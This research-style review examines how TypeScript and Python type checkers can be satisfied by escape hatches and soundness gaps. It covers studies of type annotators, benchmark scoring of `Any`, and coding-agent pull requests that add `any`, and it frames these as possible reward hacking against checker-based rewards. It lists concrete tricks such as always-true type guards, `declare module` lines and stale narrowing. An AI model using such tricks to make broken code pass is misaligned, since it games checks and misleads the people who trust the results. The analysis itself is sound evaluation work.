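- Proxies can change what a program does. A wrapped object is not identical to the original, and Siek and colleagues recount that this caused numerous problems when researchers added types to existing Python libraries.
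- Run-time checks can stop programs that would have worked. TS*, a research language that adds types to JavaScript, refuses to treat an unannotated function that returns its argument as a function from Booleans to Booleans. One of their examples works with no annotations and with full annotations, but fails halfway.

TypeScript could have had such checks. For *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (2015), Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues built a compiler mode that restores soundness with stricter static rules and some run-time checks but still outputs plain JavaScript.

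Run-time type checks would help a trainer who also runs tests, because a wrong type would cause a failure near its source even when no test checks the final value. They would not directly change a reward based on the type checker, which never runs the code.

### Gaps that need no `any`

Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) lists ways a value can fail to match its static type at runtime, even in strict mode. The gaps described below still exist. Microsoft rewrote the compiler in another language for version 7.0 but kept its structure and logic.

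**Arrays.** TypeScript lets an array of numbers stand in for an array of numbers and strings:

```ts
const ages: number[] = [23];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = ages;
mixed.push("forty");
ages.forEach(age => age.toFixed());   // accepted, but crashes
```

Both names refer to the same array, so the string added through `mixed` turns up in `ages`. TypeScript allows this because it treats arrays as covariant, which is safe for reading from an array but unsafe for writing to it. moonythm's blog post *Explaining TS’s handling of array variance checking* has a similar program and points out that `ages.push("forty")` would be an error. Python's checkers reject the second line because they don't let a `list[int]` be used as a `list[int | str]`.

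Siek and Taha saw the same danger in 2006 and made their checker reject such conversions. Siek and colleagues later showed that this choice violates the gradual guarantee. Their preferred designs accept the conversions and rely on run-time checks, which TypeScript doesn't have.

**Method parameters.** An object can promise to handle more than its method really handles:

```ts
interface Formatter { format(value: number | string): string; }
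const ageFormatter: Formatter = {
  format(age: number) { return age.toFixed(); }
};
ageFormatter.format("23");   // accepted, but crashes
```

TypeScript accepts a method whose parameter type is either broader or narrower than the one the interface declares, though only the broader type is safe. This behavior is called bivariance.

If the interface declares `format: (value: number | string) => string` instead, strict mode rejects the object. The stricter rule exempts methods so that generic types such as arrays mostly stay compatible with one another, according to the TypeScript 2.6 release notes. The team also found many unsafe class hierarchies in existing code, including some in the standard types for web pages, according to an official explanation quoted by Stefan Judis.

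Bierman and colleagues defend the looser rule with an example in which a `Person` class has an `eat` method that takes anything, and a `Vegetarian` class has one that takes only vegetables. The rule lets a `Vegetarian` be used as a `Person`, which causes no problems as long as the program passes only vegetables to the `Vegetarian`'s `eat` method.

TypeScript's handbook page *Type Compatibility* makes a different argument, using the example of a mouse-event handler passed to a function that expects a handler for events of every kind. The page lists two ways to write this under a sound rule, both using type assertions, and calls them undesirable. Closing a gap can therefore add escape hatches to code that already worked.

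**Indexing.** Strict mode assumes that every lookup in an array or a plain object succeeds:

```ts
const ages: { [name: string]: number } = { Ada: 36 };
const next = ages["Bob"] + 1;   // accepted, gives NaN
```

The earlier function `findAge` used a `Map` and needed a `!` to pass the type checker. With a plain object, the same failed lookup passes without the `!`, so a programmer or a model can remove the escape hatch and keep the bug.

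The option `noUncheckedIndexedAccess`, which `strict` doesn't include, makes the compiler report the second line. With the option on, the compiler also reports valid lookups, such as the third element of an array that clearly has three. In Python, a failed lookup raises an error immediately, so no wrong value reaches later code.

**Type guards.** A type guard is a function that tells the compiler what type a value has:

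```ts
function isNumber(value: unknown): value is number {
  return true;
}
function readAge(text: string): number {
  if (isNumber(text)) return text;
  return 0;
}
```

The compiler checks that `isNumber` returns a Boolean, but not that the Boolean is right. Inside the `if`, it infers that `text` is both a string and a number. No value can be both, so the compiler gives `text` the type `never`, which fits every return type. The function passes the type check, and `readAge("23") + 1` gives "231". Python has the same feature under the names `TypeGuard` and `TypeIs`.

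A type guard that always returns `true` is hard to explain as an honest mistake, but an incomplete one is easy to write by accident. An example guard in Effective TypeScript checks that downloaded data has a `fact` property but doesn't check that the property holds text, which the type requires.

**Stale narrowing.** After a program tests a value, the compiler narrows its type, and it sometimes keeps the narrower type for too long:

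```ts
interface Person { age?: number }
function nextAge(p: Person, update: (p: Person) => void): number {
  if (p.age === undefined) return 0;
  update(p);
  return p.age + 1;
}
nextAge({ age: 23 }, p => { delete p.age; });   // accepted, gives NaN
```

The test on the third line is correct when it runs, but `update` then deletes the age. Discarding every test result after every function call would be sound, but programmers would have to repeat many tests, since most functions don't change the objects they receive. Copying `p.age` into a constant before the test avoids the problem. mypy also keeps the narrower type after such a call, and the Python version fails at runtime with a `TypeError`.

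### Dynamic types and declarations from outside

Some wrong types come from files that the checker reads but can't verify. A TypeScript declaration file gives the types of a JavaScript library without its code. Suppose a library contains this:

```js
export function readAge(text) { return text; }
```

and its declaration file contains this:

```ts
export function readAge(text: string): number;
```

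Every TypeScript program that calls `readAge` now passes, and each call returns text. Effective TypeScript compares a library's declarations to a giant type assertion. It finds mistakes in such declarations surprisingly rare in practice, but mentions one in a mapping library that had been around for years.

Python's stub files, which end in `.pyi`, work the same way. If a module has both a `.py` file and a stub, mypy takes the types from the stub when other code imports the module. The stubtest tool compares stubs with the real module, but it doesn't call the functions, so it can miss a wrong return type.

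Published declarations have many users who can report mistakes. But an agent that can create files in a project can write its own declarations, and perhaps nobody else will ever test them.

Imports can also bring in dynamic types. In strict mode, TypeScript reports an error when an imported JavaScript library has no type declarations. Adding the line `declare module "age-tools";` to a declaration file removes the error and gives everything imported from that library the type `any`, again without the word `any` appearing in the code. mypy also reports an error when a library has no type information. The option `--ignore-missing-imports` suppresses the error, and everything imported from the library has the type `Any`.

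TypeScript has closed some of these routes. In the version that Bierman and colleagues studied, a variable with no annotation and no starting value had type `any`. In strict mode, today's compiler infers the variable's type from later assignments.

### When mypy and Pyright disagree

Python has several type checkers, and the same file can pass one and fail another. mypy and Pyright disagree about this program:

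```python
def stored_age():
    return "23"

age: int = stored_age()
```

mypy gives an unannotated function the return type `Any`, so by default it accepts the last line. Pyright infers from the body that the function returns text, and reports an error. A model that trains on mypy's default verdict can gain by leaving out a return type. Under Pyright it gains nothing here.

The disagreement can also go the other way:

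```python
age = "23"
age = int(age)
```

This code is correct and Pyright accepts it. By default, mypy version 1 rejects the second line because it infers the type of `age` from the first assignment alone. A model can therefore lose reward for correct code, and would regain it by adding an ignore comment.

Type checkers' verdicts on the same code can also change over time. An earlier version of Python's typing specification let checkers treat `text: str = None` as allowing either a string or `None`. The current version recommends that programmers include `None` in the type explicitly, so code that once passed can fail under a newer checker.

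Requiring code to pass both checkers would catch the first program and penalize the second. It would not catch type errors hidden by `json.loads`, because mypy and Pyright take their standard library types from the same collection of stubs, where that function returns `Any`.

### Soundness bugs in Java and Rust

All the TypeScript gaps above are deliberate. Bierman and colleagues distinguish such "thoughtful compromises" from blunders, a few of which have occurred in languages that aim for soundness. For example, two researchers discovered in 2016 that Java had become unsound, according to Effective TypeScript.

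Safe Rust, meaning Rust without `unsafe`, has had similar bugs. In 2015 a user reported one that involves references to references. A program can make the compiler treat a short-lived reference as valid forever by converting a function from one type to another. The bug was still open in 2024, when programmers published cve-rs, a library that used it to read freed memory without any `unsafe` block of its own. Rust's developers regard the bug as a defect to fix.

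Ordinary safe Rust has no equivalent of the indexing gap, because an array lookup past the end stops the program. A model is much less likely to stumble on the reference bug than on an unchecked lookup, since exploiting the bug takes an unusual combination of types that has little other use.

### What a count of escape hatches misses

A tool that counts escape hatches in a program's text would report zero for nearly every example in this section.

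| Gap | Would the count find it? | What can find or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| `any` from JSON parsing | No | A tool that asks the compiler for the type of each expression; checking the data at run time |
| Untyped import | Only if it also covers settings and `declare module` lines | The same tool; the checker's own import errors |
| Array covariance | No | Read-only array parameters; tests |
| Method bivariance | No | Declaring methods as function-valued properties |
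| Unchecked indexing | No | `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` |
| False type guard | Only if it also counts type guards | Tests of the guard with wrong values |
| Stale narrowing | No | Copying the value into a constant |
| Wrong declaration or stub file | Only if it also flags new declaration files | Generating declarations from typed source; tests |

The first two rows do contain an `any`, which a tool that analyses types can find. In the array, method, indexing and narrowing examples, every expression has a definite type, so such a tool would give these programs a perfect score.

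Counts of constructs, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, therefore can't show whether models exploit these gaps. Finding out would require running the code and comparing the values with their declared types. Even then, a high rate of mismatches might not indicate gaming. Effective TypeScript says unchecked lookups happen "all the time" in human code, so models presumably write them out of habit, whatever the reward. Its author had never run into the array problem, though. A rise in false type guards after training on a checker reward would be much stronger evidence of gaming, since a guard that accepts everything has almost no legitimate use.

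## How often do learned type annotators pass the check with trivial types?

A learned type annotator is a model that adds types to untyped code. It doesn't change the code itself, so a type check tests only the annotations. An annotator can pass by writing `any` for every parameter and return value, because TypeScript's compiler then finds very little to report, even in strict mode. An annotator's pass rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of annotations that are trivial types, and researchers often omit that share.

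### Three models and 513 JavaScript packages

Researchers used to judge type annotators mainly by accuracy, the share of predicted types that exactly match human-written ones. In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Ming-Ho Yee and Arjun Guha objected that an untyped JavaScript project has no human-written types to compare with, and that a single wrong annotation can make the whole project fail the type check. Their tool, TypeWeaver, inserts a model's predictions into a JavaScript package and runs the TypeScript compiler on the result. They left strict mode off because they expected the task to be hard enough without it.

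The TypeWeaver study tested three models, all now of historical interest. DeepTyper, from 2018, picks each type from a fixed list. LambdaNet, from 2020, can also predict types that the project itself defines. InCoder is a general code model that fills in gaps in a program, and TypeWeaver used it only for function parameters. The 513 packages came mostly from the thousand most downloaded on npm, JavaScript's package registry. Some packages made the tools crash or time out, so each model's percentages cover only the packages it got through, which ranged from 439 to 493.

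| | DeepTyper | LambdaNet | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages that type check | 20.7% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Files without errors | 43.4% | 25.2% | 69.2% |
| Trivial types among the annotations in those files | about 60% | about 25% | about 40% |
| Predictions that match a human type other than `any` | 32.1% | 41.5% | 27.3% |

LambdaNet ranks last on both pass rates but first on accuracy, so choosing a model by compiler results would rule out the one whose types most often match those people wrote. InCoder has the most files without errors and the lowest accuracy.

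The accuracy figures come from a small sample of 187 to 378 comparisons per model and count only exact text matches, so `string | number` doesn't match `number | string`. InCoder's file score partly reflects one package with more than 400 files, which all failed before Yee and Guha converted the packages to JavaScript's newer module system and all passed afterwards. A model that annotates only parameters also has fewer chances to make a mistake. The reversal between LambdaNet and DeepTyper doesn't depend on either of these last two factors.

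Yee and Guha counted three types as trivial: `any`, `any[]` (an array of `any`) and `Function`, which accepts any arguments and may return anything. `Function` can hide a mistake just as well as `any`. In a package called decamelize, LambdaNet annotated a helper function roughly like this:

```ts
const helper: Function =
  (text: string, separator: number) => { /* ... */ };
helper("fooBar", "_");   // accepted
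```

The separator is text, so `number` is the wrong type. The compiler doesn't catch the mistake at the call because it checks only the type of `helper`, and `Function` doesn't restrict the arguments.

### How trivial types raise a pass rate

A file fails if a single annotation causes an error. Suppose a file needs n annotations, a specific type gets through without an error with probability p, and a trivial type always gets through. If a share t of the annotations are trivial and the errors are independent, the file passes with probability

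p^(n(1 − t)).

If each non-trivial annotation independently has a 90 percent chance of causing no type error, a file with ten such annotations passes 35 percent of the time. If six of the ten are `any` instead, it passes 66 percent of the time, though the model is no better at choosing the other four. Real errors are not independent, and the trivial type `Function` sometimes causes one, but trivial types still raise the pass rate.

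Yee and Guha measured the 60, 25 and 40 percent shares only in files without errors. Files with many trivial types are more likely to be error-free, so the shares among everything the models wrote were probably lower.

The errors fit this account because the most common by far was the missing-property error, which a value of type `any` can't cause. LambdaNet produced about eight of these errors per file, InCoder 1.8 and DeepTyper 1.5. But the models differ in many other ways, and three are too few to establish a trend.

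A comparison within each model is more convincing. In JavaScript's older module system, a file imports another with the function `require`, and TypeScript gives the result the type `any`, whereas the newer system keeps the types. Yee and Guha evaluated the models on both versions of the packages. Converting the packages to the newer system removed a large source of `any` that no model had written. DeepTyper's share of passing packages fell from 25.4 to 20.7 percent, and InCoder's fell from 21.3 to 19.1 percent. Among previously untyped packages that depend on other packages, DeepTyper's share fell from 28.2 to 12.8 percent. Part of the decline came from the conversion tool, which sometimes produced broken code. LambdaNet's overall share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

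TypeWeaver itself introduced some of the trivial types. DeepTyper often predicted the type `complex`, which made no sense in context, and TypeWeaver replaced it with `any`. LambdaNet predicted `Array` without saying what the array held, and TypeWeaver turned that into `any[]`. Another error lowers the count of trivial annotations. TypeWeaver couldn't handle optional parameters for DeepTyper, and the count misses any parameter that becomes `any` because it has no annotation.

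It is also hard to say how many of the trivial types were mistakes. Following earlier work, Yee and Guha skipped every comparison in which the human type was `any`. A model's `any` was therefore wrong in every comparison that counted, and nobody recorded how often the model and the person both chose `any`. Some of those uses of `any` would have been reasonable. In one of their examples, a function returns `x + x`, and the program calls it once with a number and once with a string. The annotation `number | string` causes an error inside the function, so they conclude that `any` is the only annotation for `x` that works.

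Counting trivial types misses specific types that pass the check but are useless. The package @gar/promisify exports a function that takes another function and throws an exception if it gets anything else. LambdaNet annotated the parameter as `string`. The code passes the type check, but a caller who follows the annotation gets an exception every time.

The models learned from code in public repositories and received no reward for code that compiled without errors, so these results are not evidence that a reward led them to write `any`.

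### Error counts across whole Python repositories

In *TYPYBENCH*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models annotating Python code. They chose 50 popular repositories in which people had already annotated at least half of the functions, removed the types, and asked nine models to restore them. Each model saw one file at a time and wrote a stub file for it. All nine models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the behavior of the two metrics is still informative.

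The first metric, TypeSim, measures how close a predicted type is to the human one. For simple types it is the overlap between the operations they support:

s(t, t′) = |attrs(t) ∩ attrs(t′)| / |attrs(t) ∪ attrs(t′)|

Here attrs(t) is the set of methods and operations of type t, excluding those that every Python object has. `int` and `float` share most of their arithmetic operations and score 0.6, while `int` and `str` score 0.06.

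A type such as `List[int]` has an outer part and an argument, and TypeSim averages the two. To compare `List[int]` with `Sequence[float]`, it first compares `List` with `Sequence`, a more general type that doesn't allow changes to the contents. That gives 0.7. Comparing `int` with `float` gives 0.6, so the total is

S = ½ (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65.

TypeSim gives a plain `List` a score of 0.5 against `List[int]`, because the half of the score that compares arguments is zero when only one type has an argument. An exact-match test would give this prediction zero. For a union such as `int | str`, TypeSim pairs up the members in the way that gives the highest score.

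The second metric, TypeCheck, is the number of errors mypy reports for a repository with the predicted types, so lower is better. It includes only five kinds of error. Dong and colleagues give wrong return types as an example of what it should catch, but their list of error codes omits `return-value`, the code mypy reports for the faulty `read_age`.

These are the averages for four of the models and for the original human code:

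| | mypy errors | Types missing | TypeSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 187.5 | 50.8% | 0.363 |
| Grok-2 | 190.1 | 12.9% | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 366.0 | 9.9% | 0.804 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 127.1 | 11.9% | 0.788 |
| Human code | 141.8 | – | – |

Llama-3-8B failed to supply half of the types, yet it had about half as many errors as GPT-4o and slightly fewer than Grok-2. mypy treats a missing type much like `Any`, so the gaps added no errors to Llama's count. GPT-4o supplied nine out of ten types, which left far more for mypy to flag.

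A crude correction is to divide each model's error count by the share of types it supplied. This gives about 381 errors for Llama-3-8B and 406 for GPT-4o. Errors don't grow in proportion to the number of types, so these figures show only that enough types are missing to explain most of the gap.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error count of the nine models but left out only slightly more types than GPT-4o, so a low error count doesn't always come from missing types. Its average was also lower than the human code's, though Dong and colleagues point out that it did worse than the human code on 29 repositories. Three repositories, GHunt, gradio and gpt4free, account for the lower average. The human code had 2,230 errors in total across these three, and Claude's version had 428. Without them, the averages would be about 101 errors for the human code and 126 for Claude.

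Claude may have chosen better types in those repositories, or vaguer ones. The benchmark's scores can't distinguish these possibilities because none of them measures how often `Any` appears.

A smaller experiment shows that a model's error count can improve while its TypeSim score gets worse. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o three small repositories whole instead of one file at a time. The number of errors fell in all three, from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4 and from 6 to 0. TypeSim rose in the first repository, from 0.877 to 0.966, but fell in the others, from 0.855 to 0.601 and from 0.915 to 0.696. The researchers suspect that the model struggled to find the right information in so much text and to write out all its predictions in the required format. If some predictions were missing, that accounts for part of the fall in errors.

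### Sending the errors back to the model

Dong and colleagues ran mypy only to score the finished annotations. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses mypy in a loop that generates, checks and repairs annotations for at most ten rounds.

One study ran four small OpenAI models on 6,000 Python snippets from ManyTypes4Py, a standard collection of partly typed projects. With GPT-4o Mini, 65.9 percent of the snippets ended up passing the type check. With GPT-4.1 Mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, about 88.6 percent did.

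Of the snippets that GPT-4o Mini got past the check, 86.4 percent passed on the first attempt, so the repair loop raised its pass rate from about 57 to 66 percent of all snippets. For the other models, the loop added at most eight percentage points. The feedback could have done only limited harm in this experiment, because the models wrote most of the accepted annotations before seeing any error messages.

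The models differed much less in the quality of their types than in how often they passed. GPT-4o Mini was 23 points behind the others on passing, but its types exactly matched the human ones 65.0 percent of the time (67.2 in another passage), against 68.2 to 70.5 percent for the others. The gap in passing was larger partly because a single bad annotation fails a whole snippet, and partly because many failures came from problems unrelated to annotations, such as undefined names, missing return statements and imports that didn't work outside the original project.

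The pass rates also depend on a lenient check. Bharti and colleagues ran mypy without strict mode and told it to ignore missing imports. Ignoring imports was sensible for snippets cut off from their projects, but both settings let more code pass unchecked. Bharti and colleagues write that the check guarantees soundness, but no mypy check does.

They did notice trivial types. In their example, a model annotated a function that reads security settings like this:

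```python
def _extract_policy_properties(value: Any) -> Dict[Any, Any]:
```

The model also gave the variable inside the function the type `Any`. The types in this signature can conflict with little else, so mypy accepts it and the loop stops. The prompt had asked for precise types, but the loop's only stopping condition was that mypy accept the code. Bharti and colleagues suggest searching the output for `Any` and having the model retry those places. That would help in cases where the model used `Any` needlessly, but a model told to remove an `Any` that belongs there may replace it with a wrong type.

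They don't report how many annotations were `Any`, or whether the share rose between the first attempt and the last. The change in share would be more useful here, because if repair rounds tended to replace specific types with `Any`, that would show models using an escape hatch in direct response to a checker's errors.

### Whether `Any` counts as a correct answer

Benchmarks that compare a model's types with human ones need a rule for scoring cases where either type is `Any`. That rule affects how much a model can raise its score by writing `Any`.

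Two of the sample scores that Dong and colleagues publish show how TypeSim treats `Any` inside a larger type. In one, `list[str] | None` scores 0.75 against the human annotation `list[Any] | None`. The `None` parts match and score 1, so the two lists must score 0.5. The outer `list` matches, so `str` against `Any` must score 0. In the other, `dict[str, Any] | None` scores 0.875 against `dict[Any, Any] | None`, which is possible only if `Any` against `Any` scores 1.

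A model gets no credit for writing `Any` where a person wrote `str`, but it also gets none for writing `str` where a person wrote `Any`, even if every value is text. In a repository whose developers often used `dict[str, Any]`, the best-scoring model is one that does the same.

*Getting Python Types Right with RIGHTTYPER* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) changed this rule. Its version of TypeSim still skips annotations that consist of `Any` alone, but it gives zero to every `Any` inside a larger type, even when the human type has one in the same place. It treats `object` the same way. This removes the reward for copying, but it also marks a justified `dict[str, Any]` as partly wrong.

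Their own tool, RightTyper, instead runs the program, records the types of the values that pass through each function, and writes annotations from those records. On five well-maintained Python packages, it reached a TypeSim score of 77.2 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for GPT-4o. One of GPT-4o's weaknesses was that it often used `Any` where the developers had written a more specific type. On a set of 153 very short test programs, GPT-4o scored 95 percent and fell back on `Any` in only a few cases.

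RightTyper also produces some `Any` annotations. When the number of types it observes in one place exceeds a limit, which the user can set, it writes `Any` instead of their union. It does this because a union of a dozen types doesn't help anyone reading the code, not to improve a score.

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger also explain why they would not judge annotations by whether they pass a type check. They give the example of a function that adds two numbers or joins two pieces of text. QuAC, an earlier annotation tool, gives it this signature:

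```python
def add(a: SupportsAdd, b: SupportsAdd) -> SupportsAdd:
    return a + b

add(10, "bar")   # accepted by mypy, but raises a TypeError
```

`SupportsAdd` describes any value that has a `+` operation. Both arguments have one, but the type doesn't require that they can be added to each other. It is broad enough that mypy reports no error, but it doesn't contain `Any`, so a search for trivial types would miss it. RightTyper detects that the two arguments always have the same type and records this in the annotation, which lets mypy reject the call.

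They also object to TypeCheck in particular. A tool that watches a running program adds no types to functions that never ran. They say mypy then reports errors where typed and untyped code meet, which penalises the tool for being incomplete. Judging by the figures for Llama-3-8B, incompleteness can just as easily lower the count. Either way, an error count mixes up how many types a tool supplied with how good they were.

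| | Human type is `Any` | Model writes `Any` for a more specific human type | Share of trivial types in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* | Skipped | Wrong | About 25 to 60%, in error-free files |
| Dong and colleagues | Skipped if it stands alone; full credit for a match inside a larger type | No credit inside a larger type | Not among the scores |
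| Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger | Skipped if it stands alone; zero inside a larger type | No credit inside a larger type | Not among the scores |
| Bharti and colleagues | Not stated | Wrong under exact match | Not reported |

The TypeScript annotator OpenTau, also from 2023, takes another route and scores its output for how much type information it contains.

### Giving the model more to go on

Accuracy has risen since these studies. *TypePro* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports exact-match rates of 86.6 percent on a TypeScript collection and about 88 percent on ManyTypes4Py (the abstract gives 88.9 and the introduction 87.8). Exact match doesn't involve a type checker, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a project will pass, as LambdaNet showed.

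TypePro's method helps explain why an annotator might fall back on a vague type. In one example, a function has a parameter called `model`, but the function's code doesn't show what kind of model it is. Another function creates a `Ggnn` object and passes it in, so an annotator that sees only the first function has to guess. TypePro traces the value back through the calls, gives the language model the relevant lines, and suggests types from the project that have the right properties.

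Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026) apply a similar idea in *Prompt Less, Infer More* and also examine its effect on `Any`. Their tool, SALT, alternates between ordinary program analysis and a language model. The analysis uses both how a function is called and what the function does with its parameters. If a program calls a function with the text `"src/a.py"`, the parameter probably takes text. If the function passes the same parameter to Python's `open`, it must be something that `open` accepts, which could be text, bytes or a path object. Together, these suggest `str`. SALT adds such types without querying the model. For the rest, it starts with the functions whose types would settle the most others, and it gives the model a short summary of what the analysis has found about each incoming value.

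SALT and Aider, a general coding assistant, were tested on 12 of the TypyBench repositories with the same language models, including GPT-5.5. SALT was slightly more accurate and much cheaper. Aider also wrote 82.3 percent more bare `Any` annotations, and 66.7 percent of them disagreed with the developers' types, compared with 49.0 percent of SALT's.

For every 100 `Any` annotations from SALT, Aider wrote about 182. The developers had also used `Any` for about 51 of SALT's and 61 of Aider's. For the other 49 and 122, they had written a more specific type. This second group accounts for about 90% of the difference between the two tools.

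These figures are relative, so they don't give the share of all annotations that were `Any`. If one trusts the developers' choices, they do separate justified uses of `Any` from unjustified ones, which a plain count doesn't. About half of the better tool's `Any` annotations matched the developers' own, and a penalty on every `Any` would have punished those too.

Both tools used the same models, so differences in training can't explain why SALT produced fewer unjustified `Any` annotations. SALT resolved some types by analysis alone and gave the model better evidence for others. In this setting, many unjustified `Any` annotations therefore seem to come from giving the model too little of the program to determine the type.

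## How often do coding agents use escape hatches in real projects?

Unlike a type annotator, a coding agent edits whole projects and can respond to a type error by rewriting the code that causes it. Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what agents do in practice. In their sample, agents' changes to TypeScript projects added nine times as many `any`s as people's changes did. They don't report adjusting for the amount of code in each change, so agents may have added more `any`s partly because they wrote more TypeScript.

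### Counting `any` in pull requests

The study compares pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. They come from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub (*AIDev*, 2026). Lee and colleagues started from a curated part of it, which covers projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in that part, OpenAI Codex wrote 21,799, GitHub Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459 (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). The agents' requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and the human ones from January to June 2025 (*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, 2026). The results therefore describe agents that are now more than a year old.

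Two filters picked out the pull requests that involve types. The first used text patterns to find pull requests that changed TypeScript files and had either type syntax in the changed lines or words such as "generic" or "any" in the title or description. The second used GPT-4o twice, once to judge whether a pull request was really about types and once to review that judgement. On 50 pull requests that two researchers labelled by hand, the text patterns found 85 percent of the type-related ones, with an overall accuracy of 74 percent. GPT-4o made no mistakes on the ones that passed the first filter.

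| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at the start | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| Left after the text patterns | 1,083 | 655 |
| Left after GPT-4o | 545 | 269 |
| Mean number of `any`s added | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Mean number of different advanced type features | 5.50 to 6.74, depending on the agent | 2.66 |

Some of the type features make types more precise, and others bypass checks. Agents used every feature more often than people did, including type assertions and non-null assertions. Claude Code used the widest range, at 6.74 features per pull request, and Codex used the narrowest.

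Agents also removed `any`s from existing code. Cursor added 2.46 for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added. Devin added the most in total, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its larger number of pull requests. They don't give this ratio for people, so it isn't clear whether Cursor's and Codex's ratios are unusual.

### Did agents just write more code?

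Lee and colleagues don't report how many lines the 545 and 269 pull requests added. If agents' pull requests contained three times as much new TypeScript as people's, the ninefold difference per pull request would be threefold per line.

Their other results give some reason to suspect that the agents' changes were longer. A longer change has more room for type features, and agents used more of every kind, safe and unsafe. The gap in means, relative to the typical spread of the data, was also much larger for the range of features (Cohen's d of 1.45) than for `any` (0.32). But the same pattern could appear in changes of equal length if agents tend to use elaborate types.

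Across AIDev as a whole, however, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found relatively small differences between agent and human pull requests in lines added or changed. They differed more clearly in how the work was split into commits (saved steps) and how many files were changed. But this comparison covers all languages and kinds of work, and the pull requests that passed the two filters may be different.

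A human baseline helps show how much size could matter. In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) counted uses of `any` in 305 TypeScript applications on GitHub, all created before mid-2021 and so before coding agents. They used the JavaScript linter ESLint with an add-on rule against `any`, and found 79,735 uses in 8.7 million lines. The average application had about one use per 100 lines, the median was one per 139, and the highest rate was more than one per ten.

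At one `any` per 100 lines, the agents' 2.16 `any`s would be normal for a moderately large feature of about 210 lines of new TypeScript, and the human 0.24 would be normal for a small fix of about 23 lines. If both groups added about 100 lines, agents used `any` at twice the older human rate and people at a quarter of it. This comparison is rough because finished projects also contain `any`s that nobody has removed yet, and habits may have changed since 2021.

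### What the filters selected

The first row of the table probably isn't limited to TypeScript, although Lee and colleagues label it that way. Its figure, 33,596, is the number of agent pull requests in all languages in the curated part of AIDev. TypeScript was the main language of only 26.4 percent of the repositories in an earlier version, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The label doesn't affect the final counts, but it makes the filters hard to assess. The text patterns kept 3.2 percent of the agents' pull requests and 12.9 percent of the human ones. This gap may reflect a different mix of languages, different wording in the descriptions, or a real difference in how often each group works on types.

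The filters also determine which pull requests the result covers. The instructions to GPT-4o gave "converting from any to specific types" as an example of a type-related change, and such clean-ups add few `any`s almost by definition. If clean-ups made up more of the human sample than of the agent sample, that alone would lower the human average. The human average is also based on only about 65 `any`s in total, or 0.24 per pull request.

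The agents' counts may also differ partly because people give them different work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts the agents' pull requests by task and finds that 43 percent add features and 24 percent fix bugs. Copilot is the only one of the five agents with more fixes (40 percent) than features (33 percent). It is also the only one that removed more `any`s than it added. This may be a coincidence, since the task figures cover all languages.

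### A ninefold mean with a small effect size

A Cohen's d of 0.32 implies a standard deviation of about 6 `any`s per pull request, since the means differ by 1.92 (1.92 / 0.32 = 6). That is nearly three times the agents' mean of 2.16, and a count can't go below zero, so most pull requests added few `any`s or none and a minority added a great many. The typical agent pull request and the typical human one may well both have contained none, so the ninefold difference in means doesn't describe typical pull requests.

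A few extreme cases don't account for the whole difference, though. Lee and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the pull requests by their count and ignores how large the biggest counts are. The p-value was about 2 in 10 million, so agents did tend to add more `any`s per pull request, but the size of the gap depends heavily on a minority of requests. The median, the share of pull requests that added at least one `any`, and the number per 100 added lines would each describe the difference better than a ratio of means.

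### Why most of the human requests had no outcome

Maintainers accepted 45.8 percent of the agents' type-related pull requests and 25.3 percent of the human ones, which surprised Lee and colleagues. They suggest that projects may be accumulating technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder). But maintainers also rejected 42.6 percent of the agents' requests, compared with 2.6 percent of the human ones.

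| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Nearly three quarters of the human requests had no recorded decision. Among the decided requests, the order reverses, and humans had a much higher acceptance rate than agents. The final human acceptance rate could be anywhere from 25 to 97 percent, depending on what happened to the undecided requests. These figures can't show whether reviewers are more lenient towards agents or whether they noticed the `any`s.

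The agents' own acceptance rate also suggests an unusual sample. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 agent pull requests. After excluding the 1.7 percent whose descriptions seriously misrepresented the code, they found that 80.0 percent were accepted. Type-related requests may be harder to get right, or the two studies may have treated undecided requests differently.

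### Agents that silence errors on instruction

Lee and colleagues hypothesized that agents would exploit the type system to get past checks, and they conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success" over sound types. That conclusion is an interpretation of the counts, because they didn't observe how the agents were trained or what the agents did before submitting the code. Some of the `any`s could equally have come from habit or too little context.

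Agents sometimes use escape hatches because they were told to. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) used agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add type checking to two old JavaScript projects totaling 81,000 lines. The agents could add types in comments but couldn't change what the code did. A separate program enforced this by comparing the JavaScript output before and after each edit. When an agent couldn't resolve an error within that limit, it was instructed to insert `@ts-expect-error` and either flag the line for human review, if the error was a real bug, or explain why the code was valid.

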